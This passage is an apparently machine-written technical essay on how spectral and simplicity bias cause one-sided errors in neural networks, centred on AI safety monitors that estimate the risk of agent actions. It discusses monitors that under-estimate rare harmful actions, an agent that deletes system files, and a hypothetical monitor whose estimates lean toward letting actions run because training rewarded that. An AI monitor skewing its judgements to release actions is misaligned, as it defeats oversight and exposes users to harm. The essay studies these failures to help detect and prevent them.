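# Simplicity bias and spectral bias as sources of one-sided prediction errors in neural networks

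## What is a directional error, and what would a preference about outcomes be?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets by working through examples. Networks trained this way usually learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Spectral bias is a related tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. Both lead to errors on inputs that are rare in the examples or whose answers depend on fine detail, and these errors are often mostly in one direction. A *directional error* is an error that has the same sign on average over an identifiable class of cases. To an outside observer, it can look like a preference about what happens in the world.

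For example, a software agent that operates a phone or computer can use a second network to estimate the chance that an action will do harm, and carry out the action only if the estimate is low enough. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built such a network for phones. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, and a "Guardian" network estimates the risk of that step as a number between 0 and 1. If a network of this kind is about right on everyday actions but much too low on unusual ones, the agent may carry out a harmful action. *False Prophets* (2026) illustrates this with a network that predicts the effects of terminal commands. The network treats a variable pointing to the agent's workspace as set, as it would be on an automated build server. On the agent's own machine the variable is unset, so a command that looked safe deletes system files.

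Estimates that are too low can have two explanations. The network may never have learned the unusual cases, because few of them appeared in its training data, so it gives them roughly the estimates that fit the usual cases. Or it may give low estimates because they allow an action to go ahead, and something in the network or in the process that trained it favours that result.

Errors that come from ignorance need different remedies from errors that come from a preference about outcomes. If the network is ignorant, engineers can collect more unusual cases, give them more weight in training, or send unfamiliar actions to a human. These measures may do little against a preference, because new examples would correct the estimates for the actions they cover, but the bias could persist for other actions. The engineers would have to find what in training rewarded the preference, and until then they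 could hardly use the network to check other systems. If they instead mistook ignorance for a preference, they would scrap a monitor that only needed more data.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that searching for the action with the best predicted outcome can favour actions for which the prediction is too optimistic. The errors on the chosen actions will then tend to be optimistic, even if the network's errors across all actions are balanced between optimism and pessimism.

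### How a network learns to predict

A *predictor* is a trained network that returns a number or a probability in answer to a question and takes no other action. The input enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers, or parameters, fix what each layer computes. Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, which is the *loss function*. For the Guardian, the loss on one action is

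$$L = -\left[\,\omega\,\ell \log s + (1-\ell)\log(1-s)\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the returned risk, $\ell$ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight greater than 1. A harmful action with a score of 0.5 costs 0.69 times $\omega$; with a score of 0.01 it costs 4.6 times $\omega$.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of examples, then moves that parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

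The *training distribution* is the mix of cases from which the examples come. Harmful actions are rare in the Guardian's training distribution, so Feng and colleagues subsampled it to reduce the imbalance and set $\omega$ above 1 to penalise missed harms more heavily. If actions of some kind do harm with probability $p$, the score that minimises the loss is then $\omega p/(\omega p + 1 - p)$, which is higher than $p$. With $p$ at 2% and $\omega$ at 10 (an illustrative value), the score is 17%. The loss function alone therefore produces a directional error by pushing the raw scores upward. Feng and colleagues do not treat the raw scores as probabilities. They use a separate set of cases to choose the cut-off below which an action may run, so that the expected rate of harmful actions stays within a limit set by the user.

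A network can reach a low loss on its training examples just by memorising them, so developers judge it on a *held-out test* of cases not used in training. But an ordinary held-out test comes from the same mix as the training data, so rare cases are just as scarce in it. Feng and colleagues also built tests using apps, interface themes and languages that they had kept out of training.

An average score can reveal little about which errors a judge makes. One of the systems Feng and colleagues used for comparison, a general-purpose vision-language model acting as judge, was right 87% of the time on MobileRisk, a public test of phone agents, but caught only 29% of the unsafe cases. The published rates imply that roughly one case in twenty was unsafe, so answering "safe" every time would have scored about 95%. Feng and colleagues attribute such results to judges that default to "safe".

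### Calibration and the best available answer

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong, so we have to check many predictions together. A predictor is *calibrated* when events it assigns probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of rain falling on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%.

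A predictor can be perfectly calibrated overall and still make errors in a consistent direction on each kind of case. Suppose that 9 of 900 routine proposed actions (1%) and 20 of 100 unusual ones (20%) do harm. A predictor that returns 2.9% for every action is perfectly calibrated, because 29 of the 1,000 actions do harm. But its prediction is 1.9 percentage points too high for each routine action and 17.1 points too low for each unusual one, and these errors cancel over the whole set. Gopalan and Hu make the general point that always predicting the average satisfies calibration.

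This cancelling also happens in practice. In forecasts of Alzheimer's progression, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found prediction ranges that contained the true value as often as promised overall, but covered the well-predicted majority too often and the hard-to-predict minority too rarely. Multicalibration, a stricter standard from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires calibration within each of a collection of subgroups. The constant 2.9% would fail this standard if "unusual actions" were one of the subgroups.

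Expected calibration error, the most common summary figure, averages the absolute gap between predicted and observed frequency, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reported it for models that judge whether text is harmful. Even two of the better models averaged more than 10%, and several gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. These results are good evidence that the models of the time were overconfident, but they don't show whether the models' mistakes favoured "harmful" or "harmless".

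We can judge a prediction about an unusual action against two standards. One is the true frequency in the world, which nobody observes directly. The other is the *posterior*, the probability of a statement given a prior and all the data, which an ideal predictor would report. Suppose the data contain three instances of a new kind of command, all harmless, and the prior treated every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The posterior probability that the next one does harm is then $(0+1)/(3+2)$, or 20%. A network that returns 3% because of limits in its model, training or compute has an *approximation error* of 17 points, measured against the best answer available from its data. If such commands in fact do harm 30% of the time, the posterior is itself 10 points too low, and a better network trained on the same data would not correct that error.

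*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI whose training target is the posterior. The paper counts an answer as honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has three uses here, and arguments about directional errors slide between them easily.

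An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning procedure return one function rather than another when several fit the training data. Simplicity bias and spectral bias are two such biases. Every learner needs an inductive bias because the training data alone never determine the output for a new input.

*Statistical bias* is the average error of an estimate. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it as the expected value of the estimate minus the true value, where the expectation runs over repetitions of the whole procedure. For a network, that means training again and again with fresh data or different random starting values. Variance is the spread of the answers around their own average. For a prediction $\hat f(x)$ of an outcome $y$ whose true mean is $f(x)$, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

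$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big) + \sigma^2.$$

The last term, $\sigma^2$, is noise that no predictor can remove. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) credits this three-part form to Geman and colleagues in 1992.

Suppose an unusual action does harm 20% of the time, and five networks that differ only in their random starting values estimate the risk at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. The average estimate is 5%, so the bias is −0.15 and its square is 0.0225. The variance is 0.0004, and the noise, for an event with probability 0.2, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. These sum to an expected squared error of 0.1829, and nearly nine tenths of it is noise. Although the average estimate is a quarter of the true risk, the squared bias accounts for about an eighth of the loss on these actions. If such actions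 make up one training case in a hundred, correcting the bias completely would lower the overall loss by about 0.0002, which gives gradient descent very little signal.

Averaging the five networks removes most of the variance and leaves the estimate at 5%. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in averages of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model on hard science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change.

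In the everyday sense, bias is *partiality toward an outcome*, as when a judge has a stake in the case. Hägele and colleagues combine this with the statistical sense. They describe bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong goal" and variance as inconsistency, then ask which will dominate as models improve. But the five networks above are consistently wrong without pursuing anything. The way Hägele and colleagues measure bias is even further from partiality, because they hold one trained model fixed and count as variance only the variation that comes from changing the prompt or sampling the output again. A predictor that always returns the same number for the same question would have no variance across repeated runs, so its whole error would count as bias, including any error caused by having too few examples.

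Hägele and colleagues find that errors grow more variable as models reason longer. This is evidence against steady pursuit of one goal on the tasks they tested, because such pursuit is unlikely to produce failures that change from run to run. Consistent failures are weaker evidence for a goal, since they can also occur without any preference about outcomes. The difference matters for research priorities because they read bias-dominated failure as a sign of misaligned goals and variance-dominated failure as closer to an industrial accident. If a monitor kept missing unset variables only because it had never seen one, its errors would be mistaken for a sign of misaligned goals.

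### Defining a preference by what would change it

Partiality therefore needs a definition that does not depend on how large or steady an error is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one for agents in general, which it defines as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

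An *outcome-directed distortion* is a prediction error that occurs because of what the prediction will bring about, and that would change if the consequences changed while the evidence stayed the same. Suppose we reverse the action monitor's wiring, so that a high estimate now releases the action and a low one blocks it, and give the network this information. The action is the same, so the best estimate is too. A network that returned 5% because it never learned unusual actions will still return 5%. If the estimate jumps to 60%, the estimate depended on whether it would release the action.

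The definition does not address consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls the account by Kenton and colleagues functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether the system has subjective experience. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses "care" in a similarly limited sense, in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way.

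The wording of the question matters because some correct answers depend on the prediction's consequences. The answer to "Will there be harm?" depends on the wiring, because the estimate helps decide whether the action runs, whereas "Will this action do harm if it runs?" has the same answer under either wiring. An honest predictor would change its answer to the first question when the wiring changed, and this would not indicate a preference about outcomes.

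A system's adaptation to consequences may lie in the process that created it rather than in the system itself. Kenton and colleagues observe that a thermostat will not adjust if its heater starts to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They treat the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Networks raise the same issue because training usually ends before use begins. Suppose developers rewarded a monitor for keeping users satisfied, and users dislike blocked actions. The finished network might return low estimates however they are used, with no information about users in its input, but the lean would still exist because of its effects during training. Detecting this would require retraining the network with different consequences. A preference inside the network is a narrower case, in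 which new information about consequences is enough to change the answer.

If the creation process includes the designers, even the Guardian's upward push counts as a preference about outcomes, since Feng and colleagues chose the weight $\omega$ because missed harms are serious. That reading is too broad to help find hidden preferences. The relevant cases are those where the network or its training signal supplies the dependence and nobody chose it.

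Bengio and colleagues give a related formal definition. They call a predictor consequence-invariant if swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as interchangeable, while leaving the past unchanged, never changes its answers. The posterior meets this definition, but they acknowledge that a real network can fail to meet it without having a goal, simply by making asymmetric errors. For example, if a network gives 45% for heads and 55% for tails on a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, swapping heads and tails changes its answers. This error is an outcome-directed distortion only if it would change when the consequences of the network's answer changed.

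## Why do neural networks learn slowly varying functions first?

Spectral bias is one possible source of one-sided errors in a network that has no goal. If training stops before the network has fitted the fine detail of a target, its predictions lack that detail.

### Frequency as a property of a function

The frequency of the wave $\sin(kx)$ is $k$, the number of cycles it completes as $x$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$. A sum of such waves, with suitable sizes and offsets, can reproduce almost any function on an interval. Low frequencies supply the broad shape, and high frequencies supply sharp steps and narrow bumps. In an example from *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a network trained on $\sin(x)+\sin(2x)$ first produces something close to $\sin(x)$, and the $\sin(2x)$ part appears later.

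These frequencies describe how sharply the function that maps inputs to outputs changes as its input changes, and they differ from frequencies within the input. A photograph of a brick wall has high frequencies because its brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. But a classifier that outputs "wall" for this photograph and for all similar images varies slowly around it, because small changes to the photograph don't change the output.

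The same distinction applies to a monitor that estimates the risk of computer commands. The harm from a delete command may rise gradually with the number of files it covers, which makes the risk a slowly varying function. The risk of a command that deletes system files only when a variable is unset is much harder to learn, because two almost identical inputs need opposite answers, and a network can represent such a sharp change only with high frequencies.

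### The original experiments

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues introduced the term "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), which first circulated in 2018. They built target functions by adding ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. Their network had six layers of 256 units with the ReLU activation, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points. Every step used all 200 points, so random sampling could not affect the order in which the network learned the frequencies.

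Every 100 training steps, Rahaman and colleagues measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network fitted the waves in order from the lowest frequency to the highest. The order stayed the same when they gave the highest-frequency wave ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one, which made it contribute a hundred times as much to the squared error.

Rahaman and colleagues then added small random changes to the parameters of trained networks. The high-frequency waves lost a far larger share of their amplitude than the low-frequency ones. They conclude that a network can express high frequencies only when many parameters are finely tuned together, and that such settings fill only a small volume of parameter space. The bias therefore lies partly in how a network represents functions, as well as in the order in which it learns them.

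An experiment on real images used two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a wave added to the labels as noise. Slowly varying noise damaged the network's performance on held-out images. With rapidly varying noise, the held-out loss first fell as the network learned the true labels, then rose as it learned the noise. This delay protects a network from rapidly varying noise, but it also delays learning of real fine detail, because the training loss does not distinguish the two.

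The shape of the data also affects the strength of spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points along a closed, flower-shaped curve and trained a network to fit waves that ran along it. The more petals the flower had, the weaker the spectral bias became. A path around the petals keeps moving in and out, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can oscillate quickly along the path. Whether a target counts as "slowly varying" therefore depends on how the data are arranged in the input space. In a related classification task, two networks that differed only in their starting values classified points on the curve almost perfectly but disagreed widely away from it.

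Xu, Zhang and Xiao independently reported the same order of learning in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018) and called it the frequency principle. They claimed it only for targets in which low frequencies dominate. They checked it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, by tracking frequencies along the single direction in which the images vary most.

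Xu and colleagues later added a test that covers all directions at once. They averaged each image's label with those of nearby images to get the low-frequency part of the target, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. The error on the low-frequency part fell much faster than the error on the high-frequency part in every network they tried, including VGG16, a large image classifier of the time.

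The Jacobi method is a standard numerical procedure for solving equations step by step. In a comparison on the same physics equation, it removed high-frequency errors first, whereas a neural network removed low-frequency errors first. Something about networks must therefore explain their order, since iterative methods don't all remove low-frequency errors first.

### How the kernel sets the speed of learning

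Suppose a network with parameters $\theta$ returns $f(x_i)$ on training input $x_i$, where the target is $y_i$. Write $r_i = f(x_i)-y_i$ for the error and use the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_j r_j\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. For small steps, the change in the error at $x_i$ is then

$$\Delta r_i \approx -\eta\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

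The function $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the output at one input changes the output at another. $K$ changes during training in an ordinary network, but in a very wide one each parameter moves so little that $K$ stays nearly constant and the network behaves like a linear model.

With $K$ constant, we can split the errors into patterns that do not mix. An *eigenvector* of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training inputs that $K$ merely multiplies by a number, its *eigenvalue* $\lambda_k$. (The corresponding pattern over all possible inputs is an *eigenfunction*.) If $a_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the error, each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda_k$, so after $t$ steps

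$$a_k(t)=(1-\eta\lambda_k)^t\,a_k(0)\approx e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}\,a_k(0).$$

The product $\eta t$ measures the total amount of training. Take three patterns with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001:

| Eigenvalue | Error left at $\eta t=50$ | $\eta t$ needed to bring the error down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 46 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 4,605 |

Larger steps help only up to a point. If $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the error in the fastest pattern grows. Here that caps $\eta$ at 2, so the error in the slowest pattern takes at least about 2,300 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value.

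The overall loss can hide how little the network has learned of the slowest pattern. Suppose that pattern makes up 1% of the initial squared error and the other two share the rest about equally. At $\eta t=50$ the loss has fallen by 99%, and a developer might reasonably stop training, even though 95% of the error in the slowest pattern remains.

The update depends on the kernel, the current errors and the step size, not on anything that happens after the network gives its answer. So if the labels stay the same, reversing the action monitor's wiring does not change the remaining error. In this model, slow learning produces an approximation error but does not distort predictions according to the outcomes they lead to. Whether the remaining errors share a sign depends on the target.

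*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this result for two-layer networks. If the network is wide enough and has enough examples, the error in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues shrinks at least as fast as a rate set by the smallest of those eigenvalues, up to a small remainder. The theorem holds for any target, and a network too narrow to fit all the data can still learn these patterns.

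*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) extended the eigenvalue result to deep networks, but its proof requires a width that grows at least as the 24th power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that is $10^{72}$ units. Such proofs explain the mechanism but cannot guarantee how any real network will behave, so the case for real networks depends on experiments. In the paper's experiments, networks with three and seven layers took longer to learn higher frequencies, and the time increased at about the predicted rate.

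### Why smooth functions have large eigenvalues

Similar inputs usually have similar gradients, so a correction at one input moves the outputs at its neighbours in the same direction. If the error varies slowly, neighbouring inputs need the same correction and the effects add up. If the predictions alternate between too high and too low over short distances, neighbouring corrections partly cancel. Applying the kernel therefore resembles taking a local average, which barely changes a slow wave but nearly flattens a fast one.

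Cao and colleagues worked this out for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The eigenfunctions there are spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere, and their degree corresponds to frequency. On a sphere of dimension $d$, the eigenvalue for a high degree $k$ is of order $k^{-(d+1)}$. So a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn on a circle, where $d=1$, and about a thousand times as long on an ordinary sphere, where $d=2$.

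When the dimension is much larger than the degree, as it often is in practice, the order is $d^{-(k-1)}$ instead. Raising the degree by one then reduces this by another factor of about $d$, so even moderately complicated functions of many inputs can be very slow to learn.

In the network Cao and colleagues analysed, which has no constant offsets inside its units, the eigenvalues for patterns of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on are exactly zero. In the kernel limit, training therefore never reduces the error on these patterns.

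Cao and colleagues also trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on a function that mixed components of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The networks learned the components in that order, even when the higher-degree ones were larger. They still learned the lower degrees relatively faster when the inputs were spread unevenly, although spherical harmonics are no longer the exact eigenfunctions in that case.

### Sparse data slow learning further

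The sum in the update runs over training examples, so a region with few examples contributes few corrections. For inputs on a circle, Basri and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ grows at most in proportion to $\kappa^2/p^*$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density of training data on the circle.

In Basri and colleagues' experiment, the circle had three regions with data densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The measured learning times, from the densest region to the sparsest, were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, very close to the prediction. The agreement was looser on an ordinary sphere, where density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 between the two halves produced time ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attribute this shortfall to sensitivity to sampling.

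In this formula, the effects of rarity and complexity multiply. Suppose unusual commands have a hundredth of the data density of routine ones. The same wave then takes about 100 times as many steps to learn among the unusual commands. If the correct answer there also varies three times as fast, learning takes about 900 times as many steps. Real commands do not lie on a circle, so these figures are only illustrative.

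Giving rare examples more weight in the loss acts like adding copies of them, so the network learns the sparse region faster. But the extra weight cannot add detail that those few examples do not contain.

Uneven data density also complicates early stopping, the common practice of ending training before a network fits the noise in its data. Basri and colleagues trained a network on a slow wave plus a fast one, with plenty of data on one side of the input range and little on the other. The network needed 40 epochs (passes through the training data) to fit even the slow wave on the sparse side. By then it had fitted most of the fast wave on the dense side. If the fast wave had been noise, stopping early enough to avoid fitting it on the dense side would have left the sparse side underfitted.

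### What weakens or reverses the effect

The choice of activation function can remove the bias. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from zero to a peak, falls back to zero and stays there. In a simplified one-dimensional network, changing the weight of one ReLU unit alters the output everywhere to one side of a point, whereas changing the weight of a Hat unit alters it only nearby. For $n$ ReLU units, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows like $n^4$, reaching the order of 100 million with 100 units. For suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded and the network learns all frequencies at roughly the same rate.

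Hong and colleagues then trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on $\sin(x)+\sin(3x)+\sin(5x)$. Those with ReLU or the smooth tanh activation learned the slowest wave, $\sin(x)$, first. The network with the Hat activation showed no such order.

Another remedy is to include sines and cosines of the original coordinates, at many frequencies, in the network's input. A target that oscillates quickly in the coordinates can vary slowly in these new features, much as on the flower-shaped curve. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes these Fourier features, along with sinusoidal activations, as standard in networks that store images or solve physics equations. Both techniques concentrate the kernel on a band of frequencies that the designer can tune.

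Hong and colleagues, by contrast, still found spectral bias with sinusoidal activations, and wrote that explaining the success of such networks would require new ideas. The tuning may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues also cite a kernel analysis in which a sigmoidal network lost its spectral bias when its starting values were chosen suitably.

Designers can also change the loss. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) replaces the squared error with a Sobolev norm, which weights errors differently at different frequencies. Depending on the weights, this can strengthen the bias, cancel it or make the network learn high frequencies first.

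Changes to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, act on the eigenvalues more directly. Dividing the step along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue would make all patterns shrink at the same rate. Second-order optimizers approximate this by using the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) presents a second-order optimizer that reduces spectral bias in networks that store images. It reports that popular optimizers, including Adam and Muon, show the bias because they ignore curvature. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that Muon learns the spectral components of the data more evenly than the simpler optimizers tested. These findings can both hold if Muon reduces the bias without removing it, and the 2025 paper claims only that such optimizers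 "somewhat mitigate" it.

Removing the bias does not always help. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the bias can guard against overfitting in some tasks but hinders those where the solution needs fine detail. One case where the bias helps is in physics. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to find functions that describe correlations in certain quantum field theories. They supplied a symmetry equation, the function's behaviour near one end of its range and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the networks came within a few percent of the known physical answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this works because the physical functions are unusually smooth. They used smooth activations because ReLU gave less smooth and less accurate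 results.

By contrast, high frequencies dominate the parity function because its output flips whenever any one of its binary inputs flips. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why networks that fit parity on their training examples do badly on new ones.

### Measurements in image classifiers

Analyzing an image classifier's frequencies directly would require far more samples than anyone can compute, because the input has thousands of dimensions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two indirect measures in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. In one, they softened the labels of CIFAR-10 training images by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of images. A network had learned the wave if its predictions on new images matched the softened labels better than the original ones. Networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently fast ones within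 250 epochs.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider networks learned a wave of a fixed frequency more readily. This is compatible with the analysis by Hong and colleagues, in which width increases the bias. Their analysis considered the gap between the fastest and slowest patterns, which widens as extra units make finer patterns possible.

For their other measure, they gradually blended one image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded how quickly the classifier's output changed. During training on CIFAR-10, the output began to change faster between images of different classes and more slowly between images of the same class. The gap between these rates was larger in more accurate networks. It also grew on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, although some networks' outputs became more variable within classes too.

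Training therefore sharpens the borders between classes and can flatten the function inside them. This could make it hard to learn a rare exception that looks like a typical member of one class but belongs to another, because the function would have to change sharply in a region that training is making smoother. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did not test such exceptions, and their blends of two photographs are not natural images.

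They also found that networks most readily learned waves along directions of low, but not zero, image frequency, the directions in which natural images vary most. Denser data along those directions could explain this, in line with the results of Basri and colleagues, but so could the networks' design. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It finds that learning in very deep networks close to the kernel limit favours the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of its variation. Low frequencies come first when they dominate the data, and an input encoding centred on another frequency can shift the preference.

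### Beyond the kernel limit

A real network's kernel changes during training because its inner layers learn new features. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to follow the process in language models with little compute. Their measure, the spectral position, is a weighted average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by the sum of them all. Each eigenvalue's weight is its share of the remaining error signal. In the example with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.001, equal starting errors give a spectral position of 0.33. At $\eta t=50$, when almost all the remaining error belongs to the slowest pattern, the spectral position is 0.0009.

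Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of several sizes on simple stories, and others to predict the next pixel of an image. The spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training, as the kernel account predicts. It levelled off in smaller models but kept falling in larger ones.

Feature learning lets a network learn more of the patterns that are slow to learn, but it does not change the order in which the network learns them. When only the last layer could change, models built on trained features got further down this order than models built on random ones. In full training, the kernel as a whole also grew, which offset about a factor of ten of the slowdown. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether the slow patterns correspond to anything meaningful in language, such as sentence structure, so their results do not show which facts or cases a small language model misses.

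Other theories do not rely on a fixed kernel. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the smoothness of the network function limits how much high frequencies contribute to the decrease in the loss. But this bound does not tell us when a particular frequency will reach a particular accuracy.

In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) study models that are weighted sums of fixed functions. They prove that these models learn low frequencies first under certain conditions, but stress that this does not hold in general. They also distinguish two reasons for a high-frequency error, low *capacity* (the share of a wave that the model can represent) and low *speed* (the average rate at which it learns that share). The product of capacity and speed determines how strongly each training step reduces the error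 at that frequency.

Suppose one model has a capacity of 1 and a speed of 0.05 for some wave, and another has a capacity of 0.5 and a speed of 0.1. Capacity times speed is 0.05 for both, so they may look alike early in training. With enough steps, the first model removes all of the error, but the second keeps half of the squared error however long it trains. More training would therefore correct a risk monitor limited by speed, while one limited by capacity would need a larger network or a different representation of its inputs.

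## Why do neural networks settle on simple rules and shortcut features?

Spectral bias describes how a network approaches a single target function, while simplicity bias also affects which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. Suppose every harmful command in a monitor's training data runs with administrator rights, and no harmless one does. The monitor could learn what makes commands harmful, or it could learn to check for administrator rights. Both rules give the same training loss, but a monitor that only checks for administrator rights will miss every harmful command run without them.

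Researchers use "simplicity bias" to refer to several different claims. One is that even before training, networks with random parameters are more likely to compute functions that have short descriptions. Another is that networks learn simple statistics of the data before complicated ones. A third is that a network that could use either a simple or a complex feature may use only the simple one. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

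The definition of "simple" also varies. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in a function's decision boundary, the function's frequency, the number of parameters needed to learn it and the length of its shortest description. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions.

### Random networks already favour simple functions

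A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns one bit. With 7 input bits there are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity by the compressed length of its list of outputs, which is very short for a constant function and close to the full length for a list without any pattern.

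Simple functions turned up vastly more often than complex ones. The probability of a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ roughly obeys

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had reported this bound in 2018. If $a$ is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the bound about a thousandfold. Complex functions are also far more numerous, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. Picking a function uniformly at random would almost always give a patternless one.

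Mingard and colleagues then trained networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a random pick from them does no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did well when the target function was simple and badly when it was very complex. Larger starting weights weakened the bias toward simple functions in networks with tanh activations, and these networks did much worse on simple targets.

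Networks with the strong bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with the weak bias typically learned a more complex one. These errors in complexity do not necessarily make the predictions themselves too high or too low.

Mingard and colleagues argue that training selects among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their probability in a random network. But how much a network's starting state still matters after training depends on the training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights in an image classifier. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every network fitted over 99.5% of its training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on that scale. With the Adam optimizer the range was only 4.3 percentage points,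 and a well-tuned version of gradient descent removed the difference. The study did not track how simple the learned functions were, so training could remove the influence of the starting scale and still favour simple functions.

### Simple statistics come first

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on the order in which a network uses the statistics of its data. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first use differences between class averages, then covariances, and only later statistics that involve three or more input variables together. For photographs, the averages describe how bright each pixel tends to be in each class, and the covariances describe which pairs of pixels tend to be bright together. Belrose and colleagues extended the result to real datasets in 2024.

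Language models follow a similar progression. Very early in training, their predictions correlate with the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), and soon afterwards with the frequencies of pairs, then triples. A command monitor that learned in this order would pick up the average harm of commands containing "delete" before it learned that deletion is dangerous in combination with an unset variable. It could still learn the combination later.

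### A simple feature can displace better ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the stronger claim that a network may ignore complex features altogether. They built data with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. On one coordinate, a single cut at zero separated the positive and negative examples. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in five bands, or "slabs", which take four cuts to separate. They define a feature as simpler if it needs fewer cuts.

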